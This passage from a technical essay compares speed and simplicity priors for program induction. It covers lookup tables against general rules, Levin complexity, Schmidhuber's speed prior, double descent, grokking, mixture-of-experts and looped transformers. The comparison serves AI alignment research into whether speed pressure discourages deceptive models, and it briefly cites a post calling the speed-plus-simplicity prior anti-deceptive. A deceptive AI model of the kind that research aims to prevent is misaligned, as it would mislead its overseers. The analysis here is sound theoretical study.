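The commenter wanted to turn this into a family of "realizable-speed" priors. Each would be based on a model of physics, such as gates in three dimensions joined by wires that take up time and space in proportion to their length, and would give the most weight to whatever produces an answer soonest. This would discourage giant lookup tables even without a separate penalty on description length. Hubinger thought the idea was basically a prior on circuit size. The commenter agreed the two are correlated but expected them to differ for long wires and deep circuits. A prior on circuit size favors a circuit that is one gate smaller even if it is ten times deeper, while a realizable-speed prior would typically favor the shallower one. The commenter also suspected that short wires would favor programs that break a problem into separate parts, but called this intuition untested.

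Small tables would still be fast to read. If a rule takes 100 units of time and a signal crosses one unit of distance in one unit of time, a ball of radius 100 has room for about 4.2 million entries. A table smaller than that may be faster than the rule. The program can also keep frequently used entries near the center, as ordinary processors do with caches.

### One tape or two

The same definition of speed can give different answers on different machines, even among Turing machines. Suppose the task is to recognize strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. A machine with a second tape can copy the zeros onto it and then match them against the ones, which takes about 2,000 steps for 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones.

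A single-tape machine has no second tape to hold the copy. The standard method is to sweep across the string to check that the number of remaining symbols is even, then sweep again to cross off every other zero and every other one, repeating both sweeps until no symbols are left. With 1,000 of each symbol, this takes ten rounds, or about 40,000 steps. For strings of length N, the time grows like N log N, and no single-tape program that works at every length can avoid this growth.

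On a one-tape machine, a program that works only up to a fixed length can be faster than the general rule for recognizing balanced strings, which have some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. A machine with about 2,000 states can use them to count up to 1,000 zeros, then count back down as it reads the ones, finishing in a single pass of 2,000 steps. It fails on 1,001 zeros and 1,001 ones because it runs out of states. Suppose the training data contain every balanced string up to 2,000 symbols, along with every string that differs from one of these in a single symbol. A program that fits these data must read every symbol of a balanced string, because changing any one of them changes the correct answer. On the longest strings, the counter is about 20 times faster than the general rule with one tape, but the two are about equally fast with two tapes.

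Complexity theorists usually ignore such differences, because any reasonable machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. For instance, a circuit can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with a number of gates at most proportional to t². But these differences can greatly change the weight a prior gives to a program. If the prior halves a program's weight for each step it runs, the 38,000 extra steps in this example reduce the general rule's weight by a factor of 2^38,000.

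### Which versions of the worry survive

Parity is unusual in needing so few gates, and testing for primes is harder. In a random sample of 500 six-digit numbers, about 38 are prime. A circuit that stores these 38 and outputs "not prime" for every other number has about 760 gates in 11 levels, and it misclassifies all of the other 68,868 six-digit primes.

The rule can skip composite divisors and test only the 168 primes below 1,000. A circuit has no loops, so each test needs its own gates. Every test except the one for 2 depends on all 20 bits of the input, which takes at least 19 gates. Separate tests therefore need more than 3,000 gates. Long division is a series of subtractions, so a realistic figure is closer to 1,000 gates per test, or 168,000 altogether. The subtractions also make the circuit dozens of levels deep.

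With 500 examples, then, the table is better than trial division on all four measures, since it takes fewer steps, has fewer levels and gates, and fits into a smaller space. The theorem about small circuits doesn't help, because 500 examples are far too few to identify a rule of this size.

With more data, the measures start to disagree. The table needs about 1.5 more gates for each additional example, so trial division becomes the smaller circuit at around 110,000 examples, an eighth of all six-digit numbers. A cleverer test for primes would lower this threshold, and a more compact table would raise it. But the table is still shallower than trial division when it contains every six-digit prime, since it then has only 22 levels. It also takes fewer Turing machine steps, as long as it is stored in the machine's states. In a physical machine, the complete table would have a radius of about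 69 gate widths. Crossing that distance would take about as long as the division circuit's subtractions, so either could be faster.

The worry that speed pressure favors memorization is therefore strongest when speed means average Turing machine steps, because a table can then be faster than even a very simple rule. When speed means depth, the worry applies to rules that need many steps in sequence. It applies under circuit size when the dataset is small compared with the circuit for the rule, and under physical time when the table is small enough to store close to where it is used.

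Penalizing circuit size also doesn't remove the problem with the bouncing spheres. A program can write the collision check once and run it for every pair, so its description length is the same however many spheres there are. A circuit needs separate gates for every pair it checks, so a penalty on gates treats repeated work as if it were added complexity. This makes a circuit that checks only the original neighbors far smaller than a general one. The list of neighbors, which made the local program long, adds no gates because it is the pattern of the wires. A penalty on circuit size therefore favors the local circuit until the training data contain enough mixing.

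## Levin complexity and other mixtures of time and length

A prior that penalizes both description length and running time needs an exchange rate between bits and steps. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed the best-known one. The Levin complexity of a string x, written Kt(x), is

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t(p, x)),

where the minimum is over all programs p that print x, |p| is the length of p in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes on a fixed universal machine. Doubling a program's running time adds one to the logarithm, so it costs as much as one extra bit of length. A 200-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps ties with a 210-bit program that finishes in one step.

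*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts Kt with time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a fixed number of steps. Running time within that limit doesn't affect the measure. A third option is a linear penalty, which adds the same number of bits for every step. A program that stores answers can score better than one that computes them under one of these measures and worse under another.

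### Why time enters as a logarithm

The logarithm comes from Levin's universal search, a method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes it as a loop that starts with a time limit T of 1 and a probability for every program. In each round, the search runs every program for a number of steps equal to the program's probability times T, and checks whether any output solves the problem. If none does, it doubles T and starts another round.

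Suppose a program of L bits has probability 2^(−L). If it takes t steps to solve the problem, it gets enough time once T reaches 2^L × t, which is 2^(L + log₂ t). The exponent is the quantity that Kt minimizes. Adding a bit to the program halves its share of the time, so it doubles the search time, just as doubling t does. Levin complexity is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time this search takes to find a program for the string.

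If the best program for a type of problem takes f(k) steps on a problem of size k, universal search takes at most a constant times f(k) steps. But the constant is about 2^L, where L is the program's length in bits, so for a 200-bit program it is about 10^60. Schmidhuber regards this kind of optimality as something of an academic exercise, since it ignores enormous constant factors.

Schmidhuber also built a more practical version, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which reuses programs that solved earlier problems. It gives no program more time than the program's probability times the total search time. He first trained it to print k ones followed by k twos, for k up to 30. After about 0.3 days on a personal computer, it had found a program that works for every k. Within a few more days, it reused parts of its earlier programs to find a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle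 about moving a stack of disks, one at a time, between pegs. A stack of k disks takes 2^k − 1 moves, and the program solved every case up to 30 disks.

The solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves, so a program that stored them would have been far too long for the search to find. The general solution was short partly because the programming language Schmidhuber supplied already had instructions for defining functions that call themselves. Without those instructions, the search would have taken longer, but a stored list of moves would still have been too long to find.

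A logarithmic penalty also depends less on the choice of machine. With balanced strings on a one-tape machine, halving a program's weight at every step reduced the general rule's weight by a factor of 2^38,000 relative to the fixed-length counter's. A logarithmic penalty gives the counter an advantage of only 4.3 bits for being 20 times faster. The counter's 2,000 states would take more than 20,000 bits to write out one by one, so the general rule has the lower total of length and time penalty.

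### Two priors built from the same search

Schmidhuber based his speed prior on an algorithm called FAST, which runs programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. In phase 13, for example, a 10-bit program gets eight steps and a 12-bit program gets two. A program prints x in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. The prior probability of x is

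S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) × Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the second sum is over the programs that print x in phase i.

A 10-bit program that needs eight steps first prints its output in phase 13, where it contributes 2^(−13) × 2^(−10), or 2^(−23). It prints the same output in every later phase and contributes half as much each time, for a total of 2^(−22). Filan and colleagues showed that, up to a constant factor, the sum over phases gives a program of L bits and t steps the weight

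2^(−2L) / t.

This formula penalizes length twice, because a longer program gets a smaller share of the time in each phase and a lower weight within the phase.

Schmidhuber gives an equivalent definition using coin tosses. A machine starts with an allowance of one step and an empty program. Whenever it needs another bit of the program, it tosses a coin to choose the bit and halves its allowance. Whenever it has used more steps than the allowance, it tosses again, doubling the allowance on heads and stopping on tails. To run a particular program of L bits for t steps, it needs L tosses to choose the right bits and about L + log₂ t heads to get enough time.

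Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that counts length once, with the weight

2^(−L) / t.

This equals 2 to the power of −(L + log₂ t), so it penalizes the same sum that appears in the definition of Kt. Solomonoff's prior is the same without the division by t.

### What the two priors can predict

Filan and colleagues analyzed mathematically how well these priors predict a sequence of bits one at a time. They first considered a deterministic sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the time to print n bits grows no faster than a fixed power of n. They proved that, with either prior, the number of prediction errors grows at most in proportion to log n.

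A counting argument shows why. At each point, the predictor guesses the bit with more weight under the prior. If the guess is wrong, the actual bit had at most half the weight, so the weight of the sequence so far falls by at least half. After k errors, it is at most 2^(−k). But the program that generates the sequence contributes 2^(−L)/t by itself, so the weight never falls below that. So k is at most L + log₂ t, or 2L + log₂ t for Schmidhuber's prior.

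Suppose a 200-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits. Printing the first million bits then takes t = 10¹² steps, so log₂ t is about 40. The predictor therefore makes at most about 240 errors in a million guesses with the prior of Filan and colleagues, and at most about 440 with Schmidhuber's.

With a linear penalty, the same argument gives no useful guarantee. With a penalty of c bits per step, the number of errors is at most L + ct. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so with a penalty of one bit per step, this bound is larger than the number of predictions.

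A linear penalty can also favor storing this sequence over generating it. A program that stores the n bits and prints them is about n bits long and takes about n steps. At a penalty of a thousandth of a bit per step, generating the sequence gives the lower total only when n is between about 280 and 720. Above that range, the penalty for n² steps outweighs the bits saved by not storing the sequence. Under a logarithmic penalty, generating gives the lower total for every n above about 210.

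The two priors differ on noisy data. Suppose some probability distribution μ generates the sequence, and its probabilities can be estimated to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues compared their predictor with one that knows μ. If the informed predictor has an expected total loss of Λ over n predictions, their predictor's expected loss exceeds this by at most

2D + 2√(ΛD),

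where D grows at most like log n. With a loss of at most 1 per prediction, Λ is at most n, so the extra loss is at most of the order of √(n log n). Divided by n, it approaches zero.

The proof uses the fact that a program can reproduce a noisy sequence x by containing the rule behind μ and a record of how the random events turned out. With an efficient code, the record takes about −log₂ μ(x) bits, which multiplies the program's weight by about μ(x). The prior therefore gives x a probability of at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial, and the logarithm of that polynomial gives D.

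In Schmidhuber's prior, the length of the record counts twice, so the same argument gives μ(x)² instead of μ(x). The resulting limit on the extra loss can grow in proportion to n, so it guarantees nothing. Suppose the sequence records tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If the prior were exactly proportional to μ(x)², it would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. The predictor would still guess heads, but with almost 99% confidence, which is a problem if missing a tail does a lot of damage. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior has no guarantee for noisy sequences, but they left the question open.

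Both priors are too slow to compute for general use. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could closely approximate one of them. We could then build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the approximation assigns the lower probability. A program could compute this sequence in polynomial time, so a predictor using the approximation should make only about log n errors on it. But the predictor would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction.

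| | Schmidhuber's prior | The prior of Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | 2^(−2L) / t | 2^(−L) / t |
| Errors on deterministic polynomial-time sequences | At most of order log n | At most of order log n |
| Extra loss on noisy polynomial-time sequences | No known guarantee | At most of order √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate, any sequence | At most exponential | At most doubly exponential |
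| Time to approximate, polynomial-time sequences | Polynomial | At most exponential |

Schmidhuber's prior takes less computation to approximate because it counts length twice. After k phases of FAST, the programs that haven't yet printed x can add at most 2^(−k) to the probability of x. For the other prior, the corresponding bound is about 2/k, because there are so many long programs. Approximating it equally well may therefore take far more phases.

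Fixing a time limit in advance can produce a faster predictor. Filan and colleagues discuss a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which limits both the running time and the number of program bits for a sequence of a given length. With suitable limits, the predictor runs in polynomial time, but it cannot predict some sequences whose computation time grows as a higher power of their length. A logarithmic penalty on running time avoids the need to choose a limit before seeing the data, but the resulting predictor takes longer to compute.

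### Parity at different exchange rates

The 20-bit parity task illustrates how the three penalties apply to a rule and a table. The comparison assumes that the rule takes 200 bits and 20 steps, and that a table of m examples takes log₂ m steps per string. Stored as a decision tree, the table takes about 3m bits, with two bits per example for the shape of the tree and one for the answer.

With 1,000 examples, the rule has a Kt of 200 + log₂ 20, or about 204 bits. The table has a Kt of 3,000 bits plus the logarithm of about 10 steps, or about 3,003. Counting the time for all 1,000 strings instead of one would add about 10 bits to both totals, so it wouldn't affect the comparison. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, which widens the gap to about 404 bits for the rule and 6,003 for the table. The table has the lower Kt only when there are 67 examples or fewer, which is about the point where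 the two programs are equally long.

A linear penalty of c bits per step gives the rule a total of 200 + 20c and the table a total of 3m + c log₂ m. The table has the lower total when

c > (3m − 200) / (20 − log₂ m).

| Training examples | Length of table | Steps per string | Exchange rate above which the table wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 bits | 6.6 | About 7 bits per step |
| 1,000 | 3,000 bits | 10.0 | About 280 bits per step |
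| 10,000 | 30,000 bits | 13.3 | About 4,400 bits per step |

A dataset ten times larger makes the table ten times longer and also slower, while the rule stays the same. With enough data, the rule therefore scores better than the table on this task at any fixed exchange rate between time and length.

Under a logarithmic time penalty, the value of saving a step depends on how long the program runs. For a program that takes t steps, saving one is worth about 1.44/t bits, which is 0.07 bits for the 20-step parity rule and about a millionth of a bit for a program that takes a million steps. The table's entire speed advantage at 1,000 examples is worth one bit, while storing one example takes three.

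With a fixed limit, lowering the limit by one step can switch the choice from the rule to the table. If the limit is 20 steps or more, the rule wins because it is shorter. If the limit is between 10 and 19 steps, the rule is too slow and the table wins, even though it is 15 times longer.

Steiner's point that a table can win even when length matters still holds under Kt. A 200-bit rule loses to a table of 1,000 examples only if it takes more than about 2^2,803 steps. Each additional example adds three bits to the table, so the rule can take eight times as long before it loses. The table therefore wins on large datasets if the rule's running time grows more than eightfold with each new example, as it does for Steiner's search through mathematical proofs.

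Few practical programs are that slow, but a program can be too slow to use long before it reaches this limit. Suppose the only short rule for a task has to try all 2^128 possible keys of a cipher. On a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second, it would need about ten trillion years. Under Kt, the running time adds only 128 bits, the same as storing about 43 examples. With 1,000 examples, the rule would total 328 bits, far fewer than the table, so the logarithmic penalty would select the rule over memorization even though nobody could run it.

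In a reply to cousin_it, Steiner suggested a more principled way to set the exchange rate. If Solomonoff's prior is the right answer and the speed penalty is only there because computing resources are limited, the rate should depend on how valuable accurate predictions are compared with computing time. He tried for a few minutes to work this out but couldn't. When he considered the worst case, he got stuck on very rare cases, and he wasn't sure how to average over the rest.

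### What kind of world each prior suits

Data alone can't determine which exchange rate is right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version of the No Free Lunch theorem. Among all the functions that fit a training set, the same number give each possible answer on any input outside the set. Experience with other learning problems doesn't help, because learning from them is itself a learning problem of the same kind. Any method that generalizes must therefore start with some assumption about which functions are more likely.

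Ebtekar and colleagues choose short programs that can run for unlimited time and use everything the learner already knows. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. They do not analyze the tradeoff between time and accuracy, though they note that with unlimited computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more skeptical about using such a theory to explain neural networks. It points out that any actual predictor must correspond to some computable measure of description length, and argues that identifying a network's particular bias can only be the start of an explanation.

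If the choice of prior is an assumption about the world, physics is one place to check it. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that the simplicity prior matches physics much better than the speed prior does. The equation for the standard model of particle physics fits on one page, but simulating quantum mechanics is notoriously slow. Physicists know many faster approximations that give nearly the same results, yet he sees no evidence that nature uses any of them.

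Even a logarithmic penalty on running time heavily penalizes exact quantum mechanics. Describing the general state of n particles, each with two possible states, takes 2^n numbers. If a simulation has to update all of them, its running time adds at least n bits to Kt. That is only 300 bits for 300 particles, but more than 10^22 bits for a gram of ordinary matter, far more than it takes to write down a page of equations. These figures assume a classical reference machine. A quantum computer could simulate many of these systems in far fewer steps, so a speed prior based on one would penalize them less.

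Schmidhuber accepted the opposite conclusion. In 2000, he imagined a "Great Programmer" who simulates every possible universe on a computer with limited resources. He argued that this programmer would use the fastest method, and would be less likely to run a computation the more resources it required. A universe drawn from this process would probably take little computation. He therefore predicted in *The New AI* that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would require exponentially growing resources. He also predicted that algorithms that depend on truly random input from the environment would not scale well in practice.

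Hubinger and Schmidhuber agree that simulating quantum mechanics takes a lot of computation. Hubinger counts this against the prior because he trusts the physics. Schmidhuber trusts the prior instead, and expects the physics to have an explanation that needs less computation. A quantum computer that routinely solved problems far beyond any known classical method would be strong evidence for Hubinger's view, though not proof, since there might be a fast classical method that no one has discovered. Failure to build such a machine would be weaker evidence for Schmidhuber's view, because ordinary engineering problems could also explain it.

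Schmidhuber's claim that apparent randomness comes from a fast pseudorandom generator is harder to refute. He concedes that it is verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within any time fixed in advance, and he thinks supporting evidence may be lacking mainly because few people have looked for it. In the Serious Science lecture, he assumes that the physical world involves no probabilistic interventions. If so, there is no true noise to predict, and the missing guarantee for noisy sequences matters less for his prior. But a predictor that can't find the generator still has to treat the generator's output as noise.

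Hubinger also replies to his own argument. Fundamental physics may favor simplicity, but selection for efficiency produced many of the larger things in the world. A brain, for example, has a lot of memory but is slow at serial computation. Since saving energy usually means saving computation, a speed prior could be a good choice for predicting humans and other systems that evolved to use little energy. This is plausible, but Hubinger does not measure how well a speed prior predicts such systems.

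### What a limited observer can learn

A program can sometimes predict a system without simulating its fundamental rules. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a few simple rules, which produce recognizable objects that move across the grid and interact. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that an observer with unlimited time could simply run the rules, while one with limited time would learn the types of objects and how they behave. This faster method can require a longer program than the one that produced the data. Unlike a list of stored answers, the extra code describes patterns that recur in new grids.

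Finzi and colleagues turn this into a measure of what an observer can learn within a fixed time limit T. They consider programs that assign probabilities to data and can do so within T steps. For random data X, they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the program that minimizes the total, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure that the observer can extract, and the second its time-bounded entropy, meaning what still looks random. Raising the time limit can never increase the minimum total.

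Pseudorandom data show how this differs from Levin complexity. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed of, say, 128 bits into a long string of perhaps a million bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from true randomness. The string has low Levin complexity because a short program containing the generator and the seed can print it quickly. Finzi and colleagues instead ask how well one program can predict the outputs on average over all seeds, so the program can't have the right seed built in. They proved that, for a polynomial-time observer, such data have nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

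A learner that sees only the outputs is in the same position. Kt measures how hard it is to reproduce data once the right program is available, and is a poor guide to whether a learner with limited time could predict the data without that program.

For parity, the same sum can include a 50-bit program that gives each answer a probability of one half. Recording 1,000 answers then takes one bit each, so the total is 1,050 bits, compared with 3,000 for the table. If the time limit is too low for the rule, this program has the lowest total, and the labels count as random. If the limit allows the rule, the lowest total falls to 200 bits. The table has a higher total in both cases because it uses one bit to store each answer and two more to show where it belongs.

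A linear penalty leads to the same conclusion. If guessing takes one step, it scores better than the rule once the penalty exceeds about 45 bits per step, while the table does so only above 280. Guessing also scores better than the table at every rate. The table therefore came out ahead in the earlier comparison only because every program there had to reproduce all the training answers. A training process that counts errors in the same bits as description length would replace the rule with guessing rather than with the table as the rate rose. One that requires a perfect fit would choose the table at a high enough rate.

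To apply their measure to real data, Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks instead of all programs. For a network's length, they estimate the information it has learned, because the space needed to store its parameters can be much larger. One estimate is the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss. This is a rough proxy for the total information the network has learned, whether or not that information is relevant to a particular new task.

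In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) asked how to measure description length directly in a transformer. They proved that a transformer with enough layers can imitate any Turing machine program up to a given limit on time and memory, and that there is a way to count the length of its parameters that comes within a constant of the program's length.

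One of their conditions is that all the layers share the same parameters, so running a program for longer requires more layers but no more description length. If the layers have separate parameters, and the method stores every number at fixed precision without compression, the upper limit on description length grows in proportion to the maximum allowed running time. This resembles a linear penalty on time, although it depends on the number of steps available rather than the number a particular input needs. A prior intended to penalize only length can therefore also penalize time because of how the network is built.

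Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on short strings, then tested them on longer ones. With ordinary training, a network got 100% of the training examples right but only 56.4% of the longer strings. Under their approach, a network was trained to minimize a combination of its prediction error and an estimate of its description length. It got 60.4% of the longer strings right, and its estimated description length was about 2.8 million bits.

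They also set a network's parameters by hand so that it computed parity by a general rule. This network had an estimated length of about 870 bits and was right on all of both sets. The combined measure therefore favored the general rule, by a factor of about 3,000 in description length, but training from random parameters did not find it. In a smaller network trained to copy its input, the researchers found a possible cause in the adjustable prior they used to estimate length. During training, this prior collapsed to a single cluster of parameter values, while the handmade solution used several tight clusters, which took far fewer bits to describe.

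## What trained networks show about storing and computing

The examples so far compared all possible programs. Developers can only choose among networks that training finds, so experiments are needed to determine whether strong speed pressure would make their systems worse. Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that existing experiments are already evidence against favoring speed. He cites double descent, a pattern in how a network's error on new inputs changes with the network's size.

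### The smallest network that fits

A very small network makes many errors because it can't represent the pattern in its training data. As networks get larger, their error on new inputs falls, then rises as they start to fit accidental patterns in the training set. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains that networks well past the threshold can do better on new inputs than smaller ones, even though they fit the training data almost perfectly.

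The pattern is older than deep learning. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) credits Belkin and colleagues with describing it in general form in 2018, but traces similar behavior to 1995. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the pattern also occurs in linear models and random forests.

Hubinger uses size as a proxy for running time, since a larger network takes more computation to run. On that assumption, the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one that fits, so it is exactly at the threshold. He calls this "a uniquely bad place to be for generalization" and concludes that strong selection for speed would make a system less competitive.

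In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained five-layer image classifiers of different widths on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones. When every label is random, the best possible prediction for a new photograph gives each class a probability of 1 in 10. Near the threshold, the trained networks typically gave a new photograph's label a probability of about 1 in 5,800, because they had memorized the training labels and made confident predictions about new photographs that were usually wrong.

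But all of these networks have five layers. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that double-descent experiments vary a network's width, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of multiplications, but a parallel chip can do many of them at once. Because the number of layers is fixed, the peak appears and disappears without any change in the number of sequential steps.

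Hubinger gives a similar reply to his own argument. He says the peak seems to depend on overall size, not on depth, and cites scaling research in which networks with a very large range of width-to-depth ratios performed equally well. A heavy penalty on depth should then do little harm. He says this reply saves only half of the possible speed priors, those based on circuit depth and worst-case Turing machine steps, and not those based on circuit size and average steps. But the reply doesn't seem to save worst-case steps, because a Turing machine does one operation at a time, so a wide network takes more steps on it in the worst case as well as on average. The reply does work for circuit depth and for time on parallel hardware.

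The peak is consistent with the theorem that a small circuit which fits enough examples will generalize, because the smallest network that fits noisy labels has to include what amounts to a large table of the wrong ones. When Cheng and Spiegel randomized 20% of the labels, about 9,000 of the 50,000 ended up wrong, since a random label is right one time in ten. Even a program that could classify every photograph correctly would need about 62,500 more bits to reproduce those errors. With a description that long, the best limit the theorem can give on the error is 87%, while blind guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

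A prior can also be used to average over many networks instead of picking one. Cheng and Spiegel approximated a Bayesian prediction, which weights each network by its probability given the data, and found no pronounced peak. With random labels, the average did about as well as giving each class a probability of 1 in 10, which is the best possible result. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on one network. But their average combined 80 networks, so each prediction took about 80 times as much computation, and a developer under pressure to save time would be unlikely to use it.

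The peak also doesn't appear in every setting. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that adding label noise made it stronger. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that researchers no longer expect double descent when they stop training early, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

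A narrower version of Hubinger's claim still holds. If some training labels are wrong and a developer picks the network with the fewest parameters that fits every label, that network will probably do badly on new inputs. The developer can avoid this problem by accepting some training errors. Penalizing depth alone, rather than total size, doesn't create the problem.

Speed and simplicity can still conflict. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, larger networks in the second descent can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit the data about as well. The network with the shortest description may therefore need more operations than the smallest network that fits.

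*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* replies that some amount of speed pressure shouldn't hurt performance much. The double-descent argument also omits a benefit of speed pressure, which is that halving the computation per training episode allows twice as many episodes on a fixed compute budget. This is a reasonable case for mild pressure, but the post doesn't measure how much is too much.

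### When the general circuit becomes cheaper

In grokking, a network first stores answers and later computes them, so its size doesn't determine which it does. Early in training, it gets every training example right but does poorly on new ones. After much more training, its accuracy on new examples rises to nearly 100%.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that a network contains two competing circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers. One memorizes the training examples and forms quickly, while the other applies a general rule and forms slowly. Once both exist, weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, favors the circuit that can produce equally confident answers with a smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters).

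The memorizing circuit has to change for almost every new training example, so the norm it needs grows with the dataset. The general circuit handles new examples without changing. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit, rather than the memorizing one, needs the smaller norm.

Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, a task with 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can produce. The norm these networks needed for a given level of confidence rose with the number of examples, but it stayed the same for networks that had learned the general rule.

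They then took networks that had learned the rule from all the pairs and continued training them on a small subset. The rule already gave the right answer to every example in the subset. Yet below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to near zero as training replaced the rule with memorized answers. They also trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of these settled at intermediate accuracy, which fits the idea of two evenly matched circuits.

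The crossover resembles the one between the parity table and the parity rule, but this one depends on parameter norm rather than time. Both circuits run in a one-layer transformer that does the same operations on every input, so neither is faster.

The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the dataset size at which accuracy collapsed. Varma and colleagues had predicted this, because both circuits incur the same kind of penalty, and multiplying it by a constant doesn't change which circuit has the smaller one. Changing the exchange rate between time and description length, however, can move the crossover. In the parity example, a higher rate moved it to a larger dataset, because it raised the penalty on the slower rule relative to the penalty on the longer table.

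Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because networks can also grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect. They also expect sharp transitions mainly in tasks like modular arithmetic, where the options are an efficient rule and an inefficient table, with nothing in between. Predicting ordinary text takes many circuits that differ in efficiency, so it may not have a single critical size.

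### Adding storage at nearly constant computation

Researchers can separate storage from computation by changing a network's design. In a mixture-of-experts transformer, the block that processes each token (a word or part of a word) comes in several versions, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. A model with 64 experts that uses two per token stores 32 times as many expert parameters as it applies to any token. Researchers can measure such a model's storage by its total parameters and its computation by its active parameters, the ones it applies to each token.

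*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared these models with ordinary, or dense, transformers on two artificial tasks. In the memorization task, a model learned a phone book of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. No rule connects a name to its number, so each entry takes about 27 bits to store. The researchers increased the book from 100,000 entries to 3 million and recorded the largest book from which a model recalled more than 90% of the numbers requested.

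The size of the largest book a model could memorize depended on its total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

The other task was to find the shortest path between two points in a random network of 50 points. Each model trained on a million examples and was tested on 1,000 new ones. Here accuracy depended on the number of active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

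Jelassi and colleagues also proved results of this kind for one-layer models. To memorize random labels for n inputs, each made up of vectors of m numbers, a dense transformer needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to n. A mixture-of-experts model can do it with about √(nm) active parameters. For a million inputs and vectors of 100 numbers, that is 10,000 instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But a mixture-of-experts model that is too narrow can't determine whether two points in a graph are two steps apart, however many experts it has.

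The same difference appeared in models trained on about 63 billion tokens of text. On factual questions, mixture-of-experts models did about as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, while using far fewer per token. On common-sense and math questions, they did worse than those dense models. Above about 159 million parameters, they also had a larger gap between their accuracy on math problems from the training data and on new ones. Jelassi and colleagues take this gap as a sign of memorization.

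These results partly support the lookup-table worry. If a designer keeps computation low and lets storage grow, the model gets much better at recall but only slightly better at reasoning. However, the models in each comparison had the same number of layers (12 for the artificial tasks and 20 for text), and their active parameters varied because their widths differed. The experiments therefore measure the effect of less work per layer, not of fewer sequential steps.

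### Adding computation without storage

A looped transformer runs a block of layers, feeds the output back into the same block and repeats. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes this as decoupling the depth of the computation from the number of parameters. For example, looping one layer 12 times takes as many steps as running 12 separate layers but needs only one layer's parameters.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared each looped model with an unlooped model that had the same parameters, and with a model that had the same number of steps but separate layers. One task was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. With 32 numbers, a single layer got 0% of the sums right, one layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, and 12 separate layers got 100%. On artificial math problems, a single layer scored 24.5%, while one layer looped eight times and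 eight separate layers both scored 73.2%.

Like parity, these tasks need many steps but little stored information. The looped transformer corresponds to the parity program with a loop, and the transformer with separate layers corresponds to the program with 20 copies of the instructions. But a transformer can learn something different in each separate layer, which is useful when there are many unrelated facts to store.

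Saunshi and colleagues looked for this difference in language models trained on 250 billion tokens. The largest had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The table shows average scores for three of the models, in percent.

| Type of task | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, looped 6 times | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Answering questions about a supplied text | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
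| Math word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Basic reasoning tasks | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

On the basic reasoning tasks, such as following a chain of variable assignments, the looped model beat a model with six times as many layers of parameters. It closed 77% of the gap between the four-layer and 24-layer models on math problems, but only 52% on factual recall.

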